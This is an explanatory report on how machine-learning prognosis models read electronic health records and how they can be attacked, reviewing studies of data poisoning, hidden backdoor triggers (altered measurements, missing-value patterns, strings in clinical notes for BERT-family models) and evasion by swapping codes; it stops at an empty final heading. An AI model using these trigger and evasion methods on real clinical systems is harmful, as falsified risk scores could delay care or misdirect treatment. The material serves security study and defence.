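# Security and reliability risks of machine-learning disease-prognosis systems trained on electronic health records

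## How a prognosis model turns a patient record into a risk estimate

A disease-prognosis system is software that uses a patient's electronic health record (EHR) to estimate the chance of a future event, such as death in hospital, sepsis or a new disease. The EHR is the digital record of a person's diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures, notes and visits. Clinicians use the estimates to decide whom to watch more closely and whom to treat first. Older early-warning scores compare a few vital signs with fixed cut-offs. Newer systems apply machine learning to hundreds or thousands of recorded events. They use more information, but there are also more places where an error or a deliberate change can enter, and the clinician who receives the estimate does not see most of them.

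Most current systems process records in the same way. Staff and machines record events. Software uses code maps to translate each event into a medical code, a standard identifier such as an ICD-10 diagnosis code, and a tokeniser converts the codes into tokens, the units of the model's input vocabulary. An embedding table supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. An encoder, usually a large neural network, combines a patient's vectors into a representation of their whole history, and a small final model, the prediction head, turns that representation into a risk estimate. The encoding layer consists of everything from the code maps to the encoder.

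### From chart entry to token

The patient in this invented example is a 46-year-old woman. About seventeen months ago, a clinic recorded type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar and prescribed metformin. Today she arrives at an emergency department with a fever, and a doctor orders a blood lactate test, which helps show how severe an infection is. Her event history is the list of these entries in time order.

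ETHOS (Enhanced Transformer for Health Outcome Simulation), a research model, has an unusually well documented tokeniser. Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, trained ETHOS on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital for the years 2008 to 2019. They wrote the tokeniser's rules by hand and took only the cut-points for numerical values from the data. For the invented patient the rules give roughly this:

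| In the chart | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Age 46 | 45–50 years |
| Type 2 diabetes with hyperglycaemia, ICD-10 code E11.65 | E11, 65 |
| Metformin, ATC code A10BA02 | A10, B, A02 |
| 1.4 years without an entry | 6 months, 6 months, 6 months |
| Lactate result between the 80th and 90th percentile | lactate test, Q9 |

MIMIC-IV stores each drug under a pharmacy identifier, which a conversion table first maps to a code in the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification. Longer ATC codes describe narrower classes. A10 covers diabetes drugs, A10B covers those that lower glucose and are not insulins, and A10BA02 is metformin alone. The tokeniser then cuts the code into up to three pieces, so metformin shares its first token with every other diabetes drug. The paper's text puts the second cut after the fourth character (A10, B, A02), but one of its figures puts it after the fifth (A10, BA,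 02). A hospital that rebuilt the tokeniser from the paper instead of the released code could pick the wrong version and feed the model tokens absent from its training data.

Diagnoses follow the same pattern. The software converts older ICD-9 codes to ICD-10, then splits each code into its first three characters, the next two and any remainder. Procedure codes get one token for each of their seven characters.

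ETHOS keeps the 200 most frequent laboratory tests, which cover 95% of the tests done, and replaces each result with its decile in the training data, from Q1 (lowest) to Q10 (highest). Every result above the 90th percentile becomes Q10, so a worrying lactate level and a nearly fatal one can produce the same token. Two almost equal results produce different tokens if they fall on either side of a cut-point. The deciles are based on the training hospital's patients, even when the model is used on other patients.

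ETHOS represents time with 13 separate tokens for gaps of different lengths. It writes no token for a gap under five minutes and approximates gaps of more than a year with repeated six-month tokens. The woman's 1.4-year gap therefore becomes eighteen months, and because ETHOS then deletes the original timestamps, later stages cannot recover the exact length.

These conventions change between versions. A 2025 successor, *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025), used 19 gap tokens and reused the decile tokens for age, so that age 46 became Q5 followed by Q7. An embedding table from one version is therefore useless with the other version's tokeniser, even though both tokenisers would run on the same chart.

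Some patients are lost in tokenisation. Of the 299,721 people in MIMIC-IV, 285,622 had a usable timeline afterwards, according to the journal version of that paper (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025). The others had little structured data, or had only material such as notes and images that the tokeniser does not handle.

### From tokens to an alert

The model receives each token only as a row number in its embedding table. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a similar model on ETHOS tokens. Its vocabulary had 4,509 tokens, each with a row of 768 numbers, so the table held about 3.5 million numbers, or about 7% of the model's 49.5 million parameters.

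Training sets these numbers by adjusting them until the model predicts well. In ETHOS, the vectors for Q1 to Q10 ended up in their natural order, although the tokeniser does not encode that Q9 is higher than Q8. Renc and colleagues also found that the vectors for Q9 and Q10 were further apart than those for Q4, Q5 and Q6. A token's row holds whatever clinical meaning the token has for the model. If someone swapped the rows for Q5 and Q9, every patient's chart would look the same, but the model would process high results as if they were middling.

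The next stage is the encoder, which in most of these models is a transformer. Each transformer layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted mixture of vectors from the rest of the history, with weights that depend on the content. The vector for today's lactate result can therefore include information about a diabetes diagnosis from the year before last. ETHOS processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time, six of which hold fixed facts such as sex and age. That is enough for most people, since the median training patient in the dataset of Stibbe and colleagues had 337 tokens. The longest history had 221,352 tokens, and for such a patient the model uses only a small part of the record.

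A typical prediction head is a logistic regression. It multiplies the representation *h* by a list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

For example, a sum of −1.4 becomes a risk of about 20%. The head is small enough that a hospital can train it on its own patients' records and leave the supplier's encoder unchanged.

ETHOS estimates risk by simulating patient futures instead of using a separate head of this type. Its transformer outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token, appends it to the history and repeats until a token for death or discharge appears, which completes one simulated future. If *M* of *N* simulated futures contain the event, the estimated risk is *M*/*N*. Renc and colleagues used 20 futures per patient in 2024 and at least 100 in 2025. The number matters for rare outcomes.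 If the true risk of death is 2%, about two thirds of patients would show no death in 20 simulations and receive an estimate of zero; with 100 simulations, about 13% still would.

The 2025 system, ARES (Adaptive Risk Estimation System), sorts the result into five levels of 20 percentage points each. If 27 of the woman's 100 simulated futures include admission to intensive care, her estimated risk is 27%, which is level 2. The hospital sets the threshold that triggers an alert.

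In one published trajectory, of a patient who later died, the token for a lactate test raised the estimated combined risk of death, intensive care and a long stay from 0.41 to 0.56 before the result was in the sequence. The order itself carried information, because doctors order lactate when they are worried. The result, a Q9, then brought the estimate back down. Later, the code for inserting a breathing tube raised the estimated risk of intensive care to nearly 1.0, which Renc and colleagues acknowledge comes too late to guide treatment. A prognosis model's score depends on what clinicians do and write down as well as on the patient's body, so anyone who can write in the record can change the score.

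### How to tell whether the estimates are any good

Two common scores summarize how well a model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not. The first, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A model with an AUROC of 0.79 gives the patient with the outcome the higher score in 79 of 100 such pairs.

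AUROC can make a model look better than it is when the outcome is rare. Among 1,000 admissions with 20 deaths, an alarm that catches 16 of the deaths and wrongly flags one in ten survivors raises 114 alerts, 98 of them false. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects these false alerts because precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of cases caught. Random guessing scores an AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome's frequency, so about 0.02 when 2% of admissions end in death, compared with 0.5 for AUROC.

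Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and actual rates. Among 100 patients with an estimate of 20%, about 20 should have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If a fault halved every estimate, AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but a hospital that alerts at 20% or above would miss everyone whose estimate should have been between 20% and 40%.

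Renc and colleagues support their claim of good calibration with curves and with Brier scores (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.01 to 0.14, depending on the task. A low Brier score is easy to get when the outcome is rare. The frequency of hospital death in their data was 1.85%, and a model that gave every patient a 1.85% risk would score 0.018.

### Event sequences, hourly tables and notes

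ETHOS works on a sequence of events. An older layout, still common, is a table with one row per hour and one column per measurement. Most cells are empty at first because clinicians don't run tests such as lactate every hour, so software fills them with the last known value or a population median. Many systems add a missing-value mask, a second table of ones and zeros that marks which values were measured. Without the mask, the model cannot distinguish measured values from filled-in ones.

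Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, argue that event sequences avoid the bias that comes from choosing columns and filling in missing values, but they also describe two drawbacks. When several events share a timestamp, writing them as a sequence imposes an order that never existed. And when time has its own tokens, as in ETHOS, events carry no dates. The model must infer each date from the time-gap tokens before the event, so each gap token affects the inferred dates of all later events.

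*Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) compared the layouts on the same patients. For predicting death in intensive care, the best hourly-table models reached an AUROC of 0.806. CLMBR, a model pretrained on 2.57 million patient records, reached 0.857 on event sequences, with an AUPRC of 0.330. A far simpler method, which counts how often each event occurs and passes the counts to decision trees, reached 0.830. This count-based method scored highest on two of the four tasks, including predicting pancreatic cancer within a year (0.781 against 0.706). Small differences in the results deserve little weight, partly because CLMBR oddly predicted readmission within 30 days better with 16 training examples than with the full training set. Still, the results across the four tasks support event sequences over hourly tables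 reasonably well.

Clinical notes contain much that codes leave out, such as a doctor's doubts or a patient's living situation. One way to use notes is to extract coded concepts from them first. The model in *Foresight* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2024) does this, and the review *Clinical insights* describes the model's training data as records from three hospitals and more than 800,000 patients. The extraction software then becomes part of the encoding layer and adds its own errors. Another way is to write out the patient's whole history as text for a general language model. In the 2025 benchmark, the best such model beat all others at predicting death in intensive care by a few thousandths on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It fell behind the event-sequence models on longer histories.

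### Model families, and which of them hospitals use

A task-specific model learns to predict one outcome, such as sepsis or readmission, from labelled examples. An EHR foundation model is first trained on a large collection of patient histories without a particular outcome to predict, and developers then reuse it for many tasks.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) divides foundation models by what they produce. Encoder models such as BEHRT and CLMBR-T (the transformer version of CLMBR) output a representation, and a hospital attaches a prediction head to it. Generative models such as ETHOS output future events. Foresight and Delphi are also generative. Delphi, described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, has a vocabulary of 1,258 tokens, most of them top-level ICD-10 diagnoses.

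Models also differ in how they are trained. BERT-type encoders learn to fill in hidden tokens, while generative models learn to predict the next token. Developers can then fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on a hospital's own data or task, or freeze it and train only the head. *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) compared six frozen foundation models on 14 prediction tasks, training only the heads. Its overview shows that foundation models vary widely in their input. CORE-BEHRT, a successor to BEHRT, takes diagnoses and drugs but no laboratory tests, while others take everything. The team could not run one model pretrained at Stanford on Columbia University's records, because the two sites represent units differently.

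The models in routine hospital use are mostly task-specific. In the United States, many come from Epic, which had 42% of the acute-care record-system market in 2024. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis in which Northwell Health researchers pooled 22 external studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. Mean AUROC was 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, 0.70 for its unplanned-readmission model and 0.65 for its sepsis model, all below Epic's own figures. Epic replied that most of the studies concern first-generation models and that its current sepsis model adapts to the local site.

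ETHOS scores much higher, with 0.921 for death in hospital and 0.927 for death in intensive care, though only 0.749 for readmission. These scores do not show that it would outperform Epic's tools on a ward, because the evaluations differed. Renc and colleagues tested ETHOS on held-out patients from the same hospital and years as the training data, whereas the Epic figures are for different outcomes and come from hospitals that used the model as delivered. Such models tend to lose accuracy in new settings, and *Clin-JEPA* cites a next-token model that degraded when its developers tried it at another hospital.

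ETHOS is also not in routine use. As of the September 2025 journal article, ARES had undergone no formal usability testing with frontline clinicians. A later study protocol, *Evaluation and Comparison of Latent Health Risk Prediction Models for Clinical Triage*, describes a planned triage exercise in which participants would see ARES scores, and cautions that the reasoning behind them "is not directly inspectable". So far, the evidence about foundation models in this field comes mostly from stored records. Simpler models account for most of the evidence from working hospitals.

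### Kinds of tampering, and who has access

Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wishes. For example, relabelling deaths on one ward as survivals could produce a model that underestimates risk there. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give a chosen wrong output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and act normally otherwise. A model with a backdoor might rank patients correctly in every test but return "low risk" whenever an unusual combination of entries appears. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by changing the model's files directly. An evasion attack alters a record at prediction time without changing the model. For example, moving one test value across a decile boundary could lower the estimate below the alert threshold.

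Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. If the attacker's chosen output is "low risk" and 90 of 100 patient histories with the trigger receive it, the rate is 90%. This rate should be compared with the share that a model without the backdoor would rate low-risk. About 98% of the hospital admissions in the ETHOS test set ended in survival, so such a model would rate most of those 100 patients low-risk too. The most informative cases are therefore the patients it would have rated high-risk. A good AUROC does not rule out a backdoor, because the overall score barely changes if only one patient in 10,000 carries the trigger.

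What a person could do depends on which stage of the path they can reach. The table shows reach only, not likelihood or motive.

| Who | Stage within reach | What a change there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Record author (clinician, coder) | Entries in the event history | Evasion, one patient at a time; poisoning if the hospital later trains on those entries |
| Data supplier | Training histories and outcome labels | Poisoning, including a planted backdoor |
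| Model supplier | Tokeniser, embedding table, encoder, sometimes the prediction head | A backdoor, with no change to any patient's record |
| Hospital IT staff | Data feeds, code maps, stored model files, alert thresholds | Wrong input for every patient, replaced model parts, silenced alerts |
| Outside intruder | Nothing by right; whatever a stolen account or a breached supplier opens | Any of the above, within the limits of that access |

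## Tampering with patient records before training or at prediction time

People who write patient records or supply them to a developer can attack a prognosis model without touching its software. A backdoor attack through records has two stages, which may be years apart. Before training, the attacker inserts a trigger into a small share of the training records and changes their recorded outcomes, for example from survival to death. Once the model is in use, the attacker inserts the same trigger into the record of any patient whose score they want to control.

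### How poisoned records create a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training records. Suppose 80 of those records share an odd pattern and the label "died", although their measurements look like those of patients who recovered. Training gives the pattern a large weight because it accounts for all 80 deaths, which the measurements do not explain. In logistic regression, for example, a patient whose weighted sum is −3 has an estimated risk of about 5%. If the pattern adds 6, the sum becomes +3 and the risk rises to about 95%.

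The model's estimates for untampered records hardly change, because those records lack the pattern and so are not affected by the weight the model learned for it. For the same reason, training on those records does not correct the weight.

In a false-alarm attack, the trigger makes a patient who will probably survive look likely to die, which could divert an intensive-care bed or justify extra treatment. In a missed-detection attack, the trigger makes a dying patient look safe, which could delay care.

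### Altered measurements as the trigger

In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) demonstrated what they believed to be the first backdoor of this type in EHR models. They used MIMIC-III, which preceded MIMIC-IV and holds intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital for 2001 to 2012. The task, a standard benchmark, was to predict death in hospital from 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, over the first 48 hours of 21,139 stays.

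The attacker's trigger was a set of small offsets added to a patient's measured values. The team generated offsets that follow each measurement's usual course over time, so height stays almost constant while blood pressure drifts. Random noise would have been easy to spot, since it would make an adult's height change from hour to hour. They also left empty cells empty, because about 57% of the cells in this dataset have no value and a complete record would stand out. They limited the size of the offsets using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to normal variation in the data. The strongest trigger had a distance of 2 for any one measurement, whereas a random series of 48 values has an average distance of about 6.9.

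The team poisoned between 1% and 5% of the training records and trained a logistic regression, a small conventional neural network and an LSTM, a network that reads the hours in order. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 97%, while the AUROC on clean test records stayed about the same. The attacker needed no knowledge of the models.

The main experiment measured the success rate only on patients who had survived, for whom the trigger was supposed to make the model predict death. A normal model predicts death for few survivors, so the trigger must have caused most of that 97%. The LSTM resisted the attack better than the other two models. Joe and colleagues suspect that it relies mostly on the last few hours before the prediction, so that the earlier part of the trigger has little influence. However, a stronger trigger and more poisoned data raised the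 success rate against it to 100%.

### Missing values as the trigger

A year later, part of the same team found a trigger that models learn more easily. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a pattern in the missing-value mask, the record of which values staff measured, as the trigger. The mask has 816 cells, one for each of 17 measurements in each of 48 hours. The attacker deletes some values and fills in others until the mask matches the chosen pattern.

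Gaps in intensive-care records follow typical patterns, so a random mask looks wrong. The team therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates new examples resembling its training data, to produce believable masks. They compared generated masks with genuine ones and found that about 45% of these pairs were more alike than the median pair of genuine masks, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. This is good evidence that the masks would pass a simple automated comparison. The team also claim that human inspectors would be unlikely to notice the masks, but they did not test this with people.

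Against a linear model, the simplest of the four tested, the mask trigger succeeded 98% of the time with 0.4% of the training data poisoned. The 2021 noise trigger required poisoning 3% for the same result. Joe and colleagues attribute the difference to the mask trigger being the same in every patient, whereas the noise trigger changes only cells that hold a value and so varies between patients.

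In the false-alarm test, the team added the trigger to the record of every survivor in the test set and did not alter the records of patients who died. With 2% of the training data poisoned, AUPRC fell by up to 0.45, to below 0.115, the score for random guessing when 11.5% of patients in the test set died. This means the models ranked survivors with the trigger above patients who died. On clean records, AUPRC fell by only about 0.01 on average.

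When the outcome is rare, an attacker attempting the missed-detection version has few records to relabel. Deaths made up 13.5% of the training records, so poisoning 5% of the data by relabelling deaths as survivals changed more than a third of them. The clean AUPRC then dropped visibly, because the model had too few real deaths left to learn from. The limit is tighter in hospital-wide data. Only 1.85% of the admissions that Renc and colleagues used for ETHOS ended in death, so relabelling every death would poison less than 2% of the data.

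### Aiming at one group of patients

Joe and colleagues also built a backdoor meant to work only for patients weighing more than 80 kg. They first tried putting the trigger into heavier patients' records and changing the recorded outcomes. The resulting models misjudged patients with the trigger regardless of weight, because training had linked the false outcome to the trigger alone.

In the second attempt, the team also put the trigger into some lighter patients' records, equal to 2.5% of the data, and left those outcomes correct. The models now had to use both the trigger and body weight to fit the training data. This worked better. For heavier patients with the trigger, AUPRC fell below the level of random guessing in most cases, and performance for lighter patients was less affected.

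The exceptions were the linear model and the small neural network in the missed-detection direction. A linear model adds up separate contributions from each input, so it cannot directly represent a pattern that matters only in heavy patients. This may explain its result. The targeted attack is also harder to carry out, because the attacker must control records from both groups. Joe and colleagues describe it as most threatening when the attacker controls the whole dataset before its release.

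### Clinical notes as the trigger

An attacker can also place a trigger in text. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) attacked four BERT-family language models that predict death in hospital from the notes in MIMIC-III. The trigger was a short string of letters with no clinical meaning. They trained on 14,068 hospital visits and tested on 3,107.

| Model | Attack success rate | AUROC on clean notes, with backdoor | AUROC on clean notes, without backdoor |
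|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 91% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| BioRoberta | 91% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BioBERT | 90% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| BERT | 88% | 0.76 | 0.77 |

BioRoberta scored higher with the backdoor than without it. A backdoor has no obvious way to improve a model, so differences of a few hundredths in this experiment probably come from chance variation between training runs. A larger difference in a second experiment is harder to attribute to chance. The clean AUROC for ClinicalBERT was 0.75 or 0.91 depending on the direction of the attack, and the paper gives no convincing reason for the gap.

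The success rates also need to be compared with how often the model makes the same errors without the trigger, which the paper does not report. When Lyu and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT to call dying patients "alive", the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time. The same model classified 89.5% of clean visits correctly, so it made about 326 errors on a test set in which only 359 patients died. If nearly all of those errors were missed deaths, the model would have called about nine in ten dying patients "alive" without the trigger. The result for the opposite attack, which made the model predict death for survivors, is much more convincing. In that case the model made about 339 errors on clean visits, so it can have wrongly flagged at most 12% of the 2,748 survivors without the trigger, compared with 90.3% with it.

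*BadCLM* also assumes a stronger attacker than the other two studies. Besides poisoning the data, Lyu and colleagues changed the training procedure by adding a term that pushes some of the model's attention heads, the components that control which words influence one another, to concentrate on the trigger. This requires control over training, which someone who supplies a ready-trained model has and a clerk who types notes does not. A supplier could even alter the model's weights directly, without poisoning any records.

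### Why clean tests and calibration curves miss the backdoor

A hospital normally tests a model on records that the developer kept out of training. If those records are clean, the test does not activate the backdoor. The mask's 816 cells allow 2^816 patterns, so the chance that an ordinary patient's missing values will match the trigger is practically zero.

Calibration curves also fail to reveal the poisoning when no test patient carries the trigger. In the 2022 study, the curves for clean and poisoned models differed by at most 0.04. Checking subgroups separately would not have exposed the 80 kg version either, because heavier patients without the trigger received ordinary estimates.

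Testing on records from the poisoned collection can hide a backdoor and even raise the model's score. If a developer splits already tampered data into training and test sets, some test records carry both the trigger and the false outcome. A model with the backdoor predicts those false outcomes well, and the test counts them as correct.

### Evasion: changing the record and leaving the model alone

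Evasion attacks need no poisoned training data, only a well-chosen change to one patient's record at prediction time.

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) tested record tampering on 37,559 MIMIC-III records with 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory values over 48 hours. Their LSTM predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.91. The attack used the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, to search for an altered record that reversed a correct prediction. A penalty on the total amount of change kept most entries as they were.

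For more than half of the patients, the attack could change the prediction from "will survive" to "will die" by altering about 27 of 912 entries (about 3%). No alteration exceeded 15% of the measurement's range, calculated after outliers were replaced. Changing "will die" to "will survive" was harder. Entries from the final hours mattered most overall, although respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium were more sensitive at earlier points.

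The team ranked the 19 measurements to show clinicians which ones could do the most harm if measured or typed wrongly. Sodium, arterial carbon dioxide and bicarbonate ranked highest when the attack made survivors look likely to die. Creatinine, sodium and lactate ranked highest when it made patients who died look likely to survive. Body temperature was near the bottom of both lists.

The score behind these rankings is how often the attack changed an entry, multiplied by the largest change it made to that entry in any patient. A high score can therefore mean that the model is very sensitive to a measurement, or that the attack had to change it a lot. Large changes probably contribute to the scores for creatinine (1.95) and sodium (1.48) in the harder direction, which are far above any score in the easier direction.

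### Swapping codes

An attacker targeting a model that reads medical codes has to replace, add or remove whole codes, because a code can't be changed by a small amount. Early attacks on code sequences, such as LAVA, assumed that the attacker had access to the model's internals. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) dropped that assumption because companies often keep their models private and return only a score.

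Ye and colleagues' method first removes each visit, and each code within a visit, to estimate how much it contributes to the risk score. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, then selects the positions to attack. At each position, the method tries other codes from the same ICD-9 category and keeps the one that changes the score most. They tested it against three risk models on datasets for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. It had the highest average success rate of the black-box methods they compared, and on the dementia data it even beat LAVA.

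Restricting swaps to one category makes the altered history look plausible to a reader. For example, type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar (E11.65 in ICD-10) might become type 2 diabetes without complications (E11.9). In ETHOS, this swap would change only the second token, since both codes share the first, E11. The two codes still differ medically, and a clinician who knew the patient might notice the change. The method also has to score many trial versions of the same patient's record, which a hospital could see in its query logs.

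*SurvAttack* (2024) extends the approach to survival models, which estimate how long a patient has until an event. It also adds and removes codes, using the coding hierarchy and which codes usually occur together to keep the altered record believable. In one example, the model's predicted survival time fell from 6.0 to 4.3 (the true value was 6.9), making the patient look more urgent than others competing for attention. One of the changes replaced a sedative with another drug from the same class.

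None of these evasion studies attacked an EHR foundation model like ETHOS. Such models use longer histories and often include laboratory results and drugs as well as diagnoses, so changing one code might affect the prediction less. But they also pass information from each event to every later one, which could help an attacker.

### What a security review found when it ran its own tests

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 101 articles on attacks and defences in healthcare AI. They found that 41.1% of the research dealt with diagnosis from images and only 2% with disease-risk prediction. The 2% figure is a little low for this report's purposes, because they classify the studies by Sun and by Joe as diagnostics, but disease-risk prediction has still been studied much less than diagnosis from images.

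To fill part of the gap, the team ran two poisoning tests on the MIMIC-III mortality benchmark. The first used a backdoor triggered by random shifts in numerical measurements that can plausibly change during a stay, a cruder trigger than those of Joe and colleagues. With 1% of the data poisoned, a logistic regression gave the attacker's chosen output for 94% of the records with the trigger, and its accuracy on clean records barely changed.

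The second test reversed the outcome labels of randomly chosen training records, without a trigger, to see whether the models would perform worse for all patients. Chang and colleagues concluded that most models were robust. With 10% of the labels reversed, the accuracy of a decision tree fell from 0.865 to 0.776, but the other five models lost at most about two percentage points.

Accuracy alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Two of the models, a support vector machine and the logistic regression, scored exactly 0.885 before any poisoning. About 11.5% of the patients in this benchmark's test set died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would also score 0.885. With half of the labels reversed, the support vector machine scored 0.115, the same as a model that predicted death for everyone. These two models may have predicted death for almost nobody even before the poisoning,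 in which case accuracy could not show whether they had become worse at ranking patients by risk. AUROC or AUPRC would have been better measures.

The same doubt applies to the 94% backdoor result. The description omits which outcome the trigger was meant to produce. If it was survival, a logistic regression that predicts survival for nearly everyone could reach a similar figure without a backdoor. The two studies by Joe and colleagues remain the better evidence.

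### How many poisoned records are enough

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) review 41 security studies and conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They also argue that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the dataset. If they are right, collecting more data does not protect a system from poisoning.

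The numbers from MIMIC-III fit the first half of this claim. The benchmark has 21,139 stays in total, so the 0.4% that sufficed against the linear model was at most 85 records, and 2% was at most 423. But an experiment with one dataset size cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of altered records or on their share of the data. If a developer had a million stays, an attacker would still need only about 85 records if the number matters, but about 4,000 if the share does.

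Abtahi and colleagues support their view by pointing out that training passes over the data several times, so 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger over three to five passes. This argument is weak by itself, because every clean record is repeated just as often. A better reason is that clean records do not contain the trigger, so they provide no counterexamples to it, however many there are.

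Abtahi and colleagues' direct evidence comes largely from other kinds of model. The table supporting their claim covers language models, image classifiers and scheduling agents, but no models that predict risk from codes, vital signs or laboratory values. The image experiments used mostly standard photo collections, with "some medical imaging datasets". The main reference list includes neither study by Joe and colleagues. *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, a 2025 preprint about language models, is an important source for the claim that dataset size is irrelevant. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they reviewed included no models larger than 13 billion parameters.

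The number of poisoned records needed to plant a backdoor can vary widely. Chang and colleagues tested a short waveform as the trigger in a deep network trained on heart tracings. The backdoor never worked when 1% of the recordings (at most 85) were poisoned, but it worked 98% of the time at 5% (at most 426). By contrast, 85 samples were enough for a missing-value trigger in a linear model. For hospital risk models trained on small datasets, a few hundred poisoned records is a sensible planning assumption. None of these studies tested that assumption on large datasets, although a simple experiment could do so by holding the number of poisoned records constant and increasing the number of clean ones.

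### What an attacker would need in a real hospital

The published attacks differ greatly in the access they assume.

| Attack | Before training | At prediction time | Knowledge of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered measurements (Joe and colleagues, 2021) | Records and outcome labels | Most measured values over 48 hours | None |
| Missing values (Joe and colleagues, 2022) | Records and outcome labels | Which of 816 cells contain a value | That it uses a mask |
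| Clinical notes (Lyu and colleagues) | Records, labels and the training procedure | Text in the patient's notes | Full control of training |
| Evasion on measurements (Sun and colleagues) | None | About 3% of entries | Internal gradients |
| Evasion on codes (Ye and colleagues) | None | A limited number of diagnosis codes | Risk scores for many trial versions |

All three backdoors require access to patient records both before training and at prediction time. A company that supplies training data can plant a trigger but usually cannot write in a patient's chart two years later, while a nurse who can write in the chart may not know which records will train the next model. An attacker can most easily get both kinds of access when a hospital retrains a model on its own records, because the same employee can then enter data used at both stages. Otherwise the attacker needs an accomplice or a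 second break-in.

Changing the outcome labels would also be harder in a hospital than in the benchmark. A researcher can turn a death into a survival by editing one number in a file, but a hospital death is also recorded in discharge papers, bills and official registers. Staff would be unlikely to overlook a patient marked as dead who comes back for an appointment. Death in hospital is convenient to study, but it may be one of the harder labels to poison. Outcomes such as sepsis, which developers often infer from codes and test results, would be easier to falsify.

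Joe and colleagues note that the missing-value attack is also difficult to carry out against a model that does not use masks. ETHOS, for example, has no mask because its input is a sequence of events, with no entry for a test that never took place. Such models may still be vulnerable, because the choice of tests can affect their predictions. The mere presence of a lactate order changed ETHOS's risk estimate, but it is not known whether an attacker could turn this effect into a reliable trigger.

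Nearly all the measurement-based evidence comes from one dataset, MIMIC-III. The three backdoor studies, the evasion study by Sun and colleagues and the review's tests on risk prediction all used it to predict death in hospital. Chang and colleagues explain that most healthcare datasets are private and that ethical concerns keep researchers from attacking live systems. The results show that these models can learn a backdoor, but they provide little evidence of how often an attack would survive a real hospital's data feeds, corrections and retraining schedule.

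### Motives, and whether it has happened

Money is the most plausible motive for tampering. Chang and colleagues describe clinicians who might manipulate a model's output to justify unnecessary treatment or to support phantom billing (charging for services the patient never received). They cite a case in which the US Department of Justice charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in actual losses. The review presents this as healthcare fraud and does not report that anyone tampered with a prediction model. The case shows that some professionals will falsify claims for money, but most of them would have no reason to attack a prognosis model unless its score helped decide what an insurer pays for.

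Fraud could still poison a model by accident. If a clinic invents diagnoses to increase its income and a developer later trains on those records, the training data will include patients labeled with diseases they never had. Honest changes in coding practice can also distort training data.

Patients have motives too. Someone on a waiting list for surgery might want to look sicker, the situation *SurvAttack* simulates, and someone who fears stigma might want a condition to go undetected. Patients can rarely reach the model or their laboratory results, but they control what they tell a doctor or enter in a telemedicine form. Insurers and other outside organisations may have the strongest financial incentives, according to Chang and colleagues, but they have little access and would probably need help from an insider. Abtahi and colleagues add three more motives: sabotage of a competitor, ideological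 hostility to a particular population and deliberate harm to patients.

The most elaborate of Abtahi and colleagues' eight scenarios has 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. AI software transcribes the visits, and the hospital later trains its models on the transcripts. They estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. They rate their confidence in this scenario as low and note that it has no precedent. It would also depend on several hundred people keeping a secret for at least a year.

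Neither review describes a confirmed case of someone poisoning or evading a hospital's prognosis model. Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are "not documented incidents". They estimate, from expert judgement, that an attack would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and sometimes for years. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because regulators rarely require tests for such tampering and the effect of a successful backdoor would look like an ordinary wrong prediction.

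## Tampering with the encoding layer

An attacker can alter the encoding layer without changing any patient's record, because the alteration takes effect only when software turns the recorded events into numbers. The backdoors described so far required access to records before training and again at prediction time. An attacker who can change the model's files needs access to them only once, and does not have to edit any records if some patients already have the code that acts as the trigger.

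### What a change to each part would do

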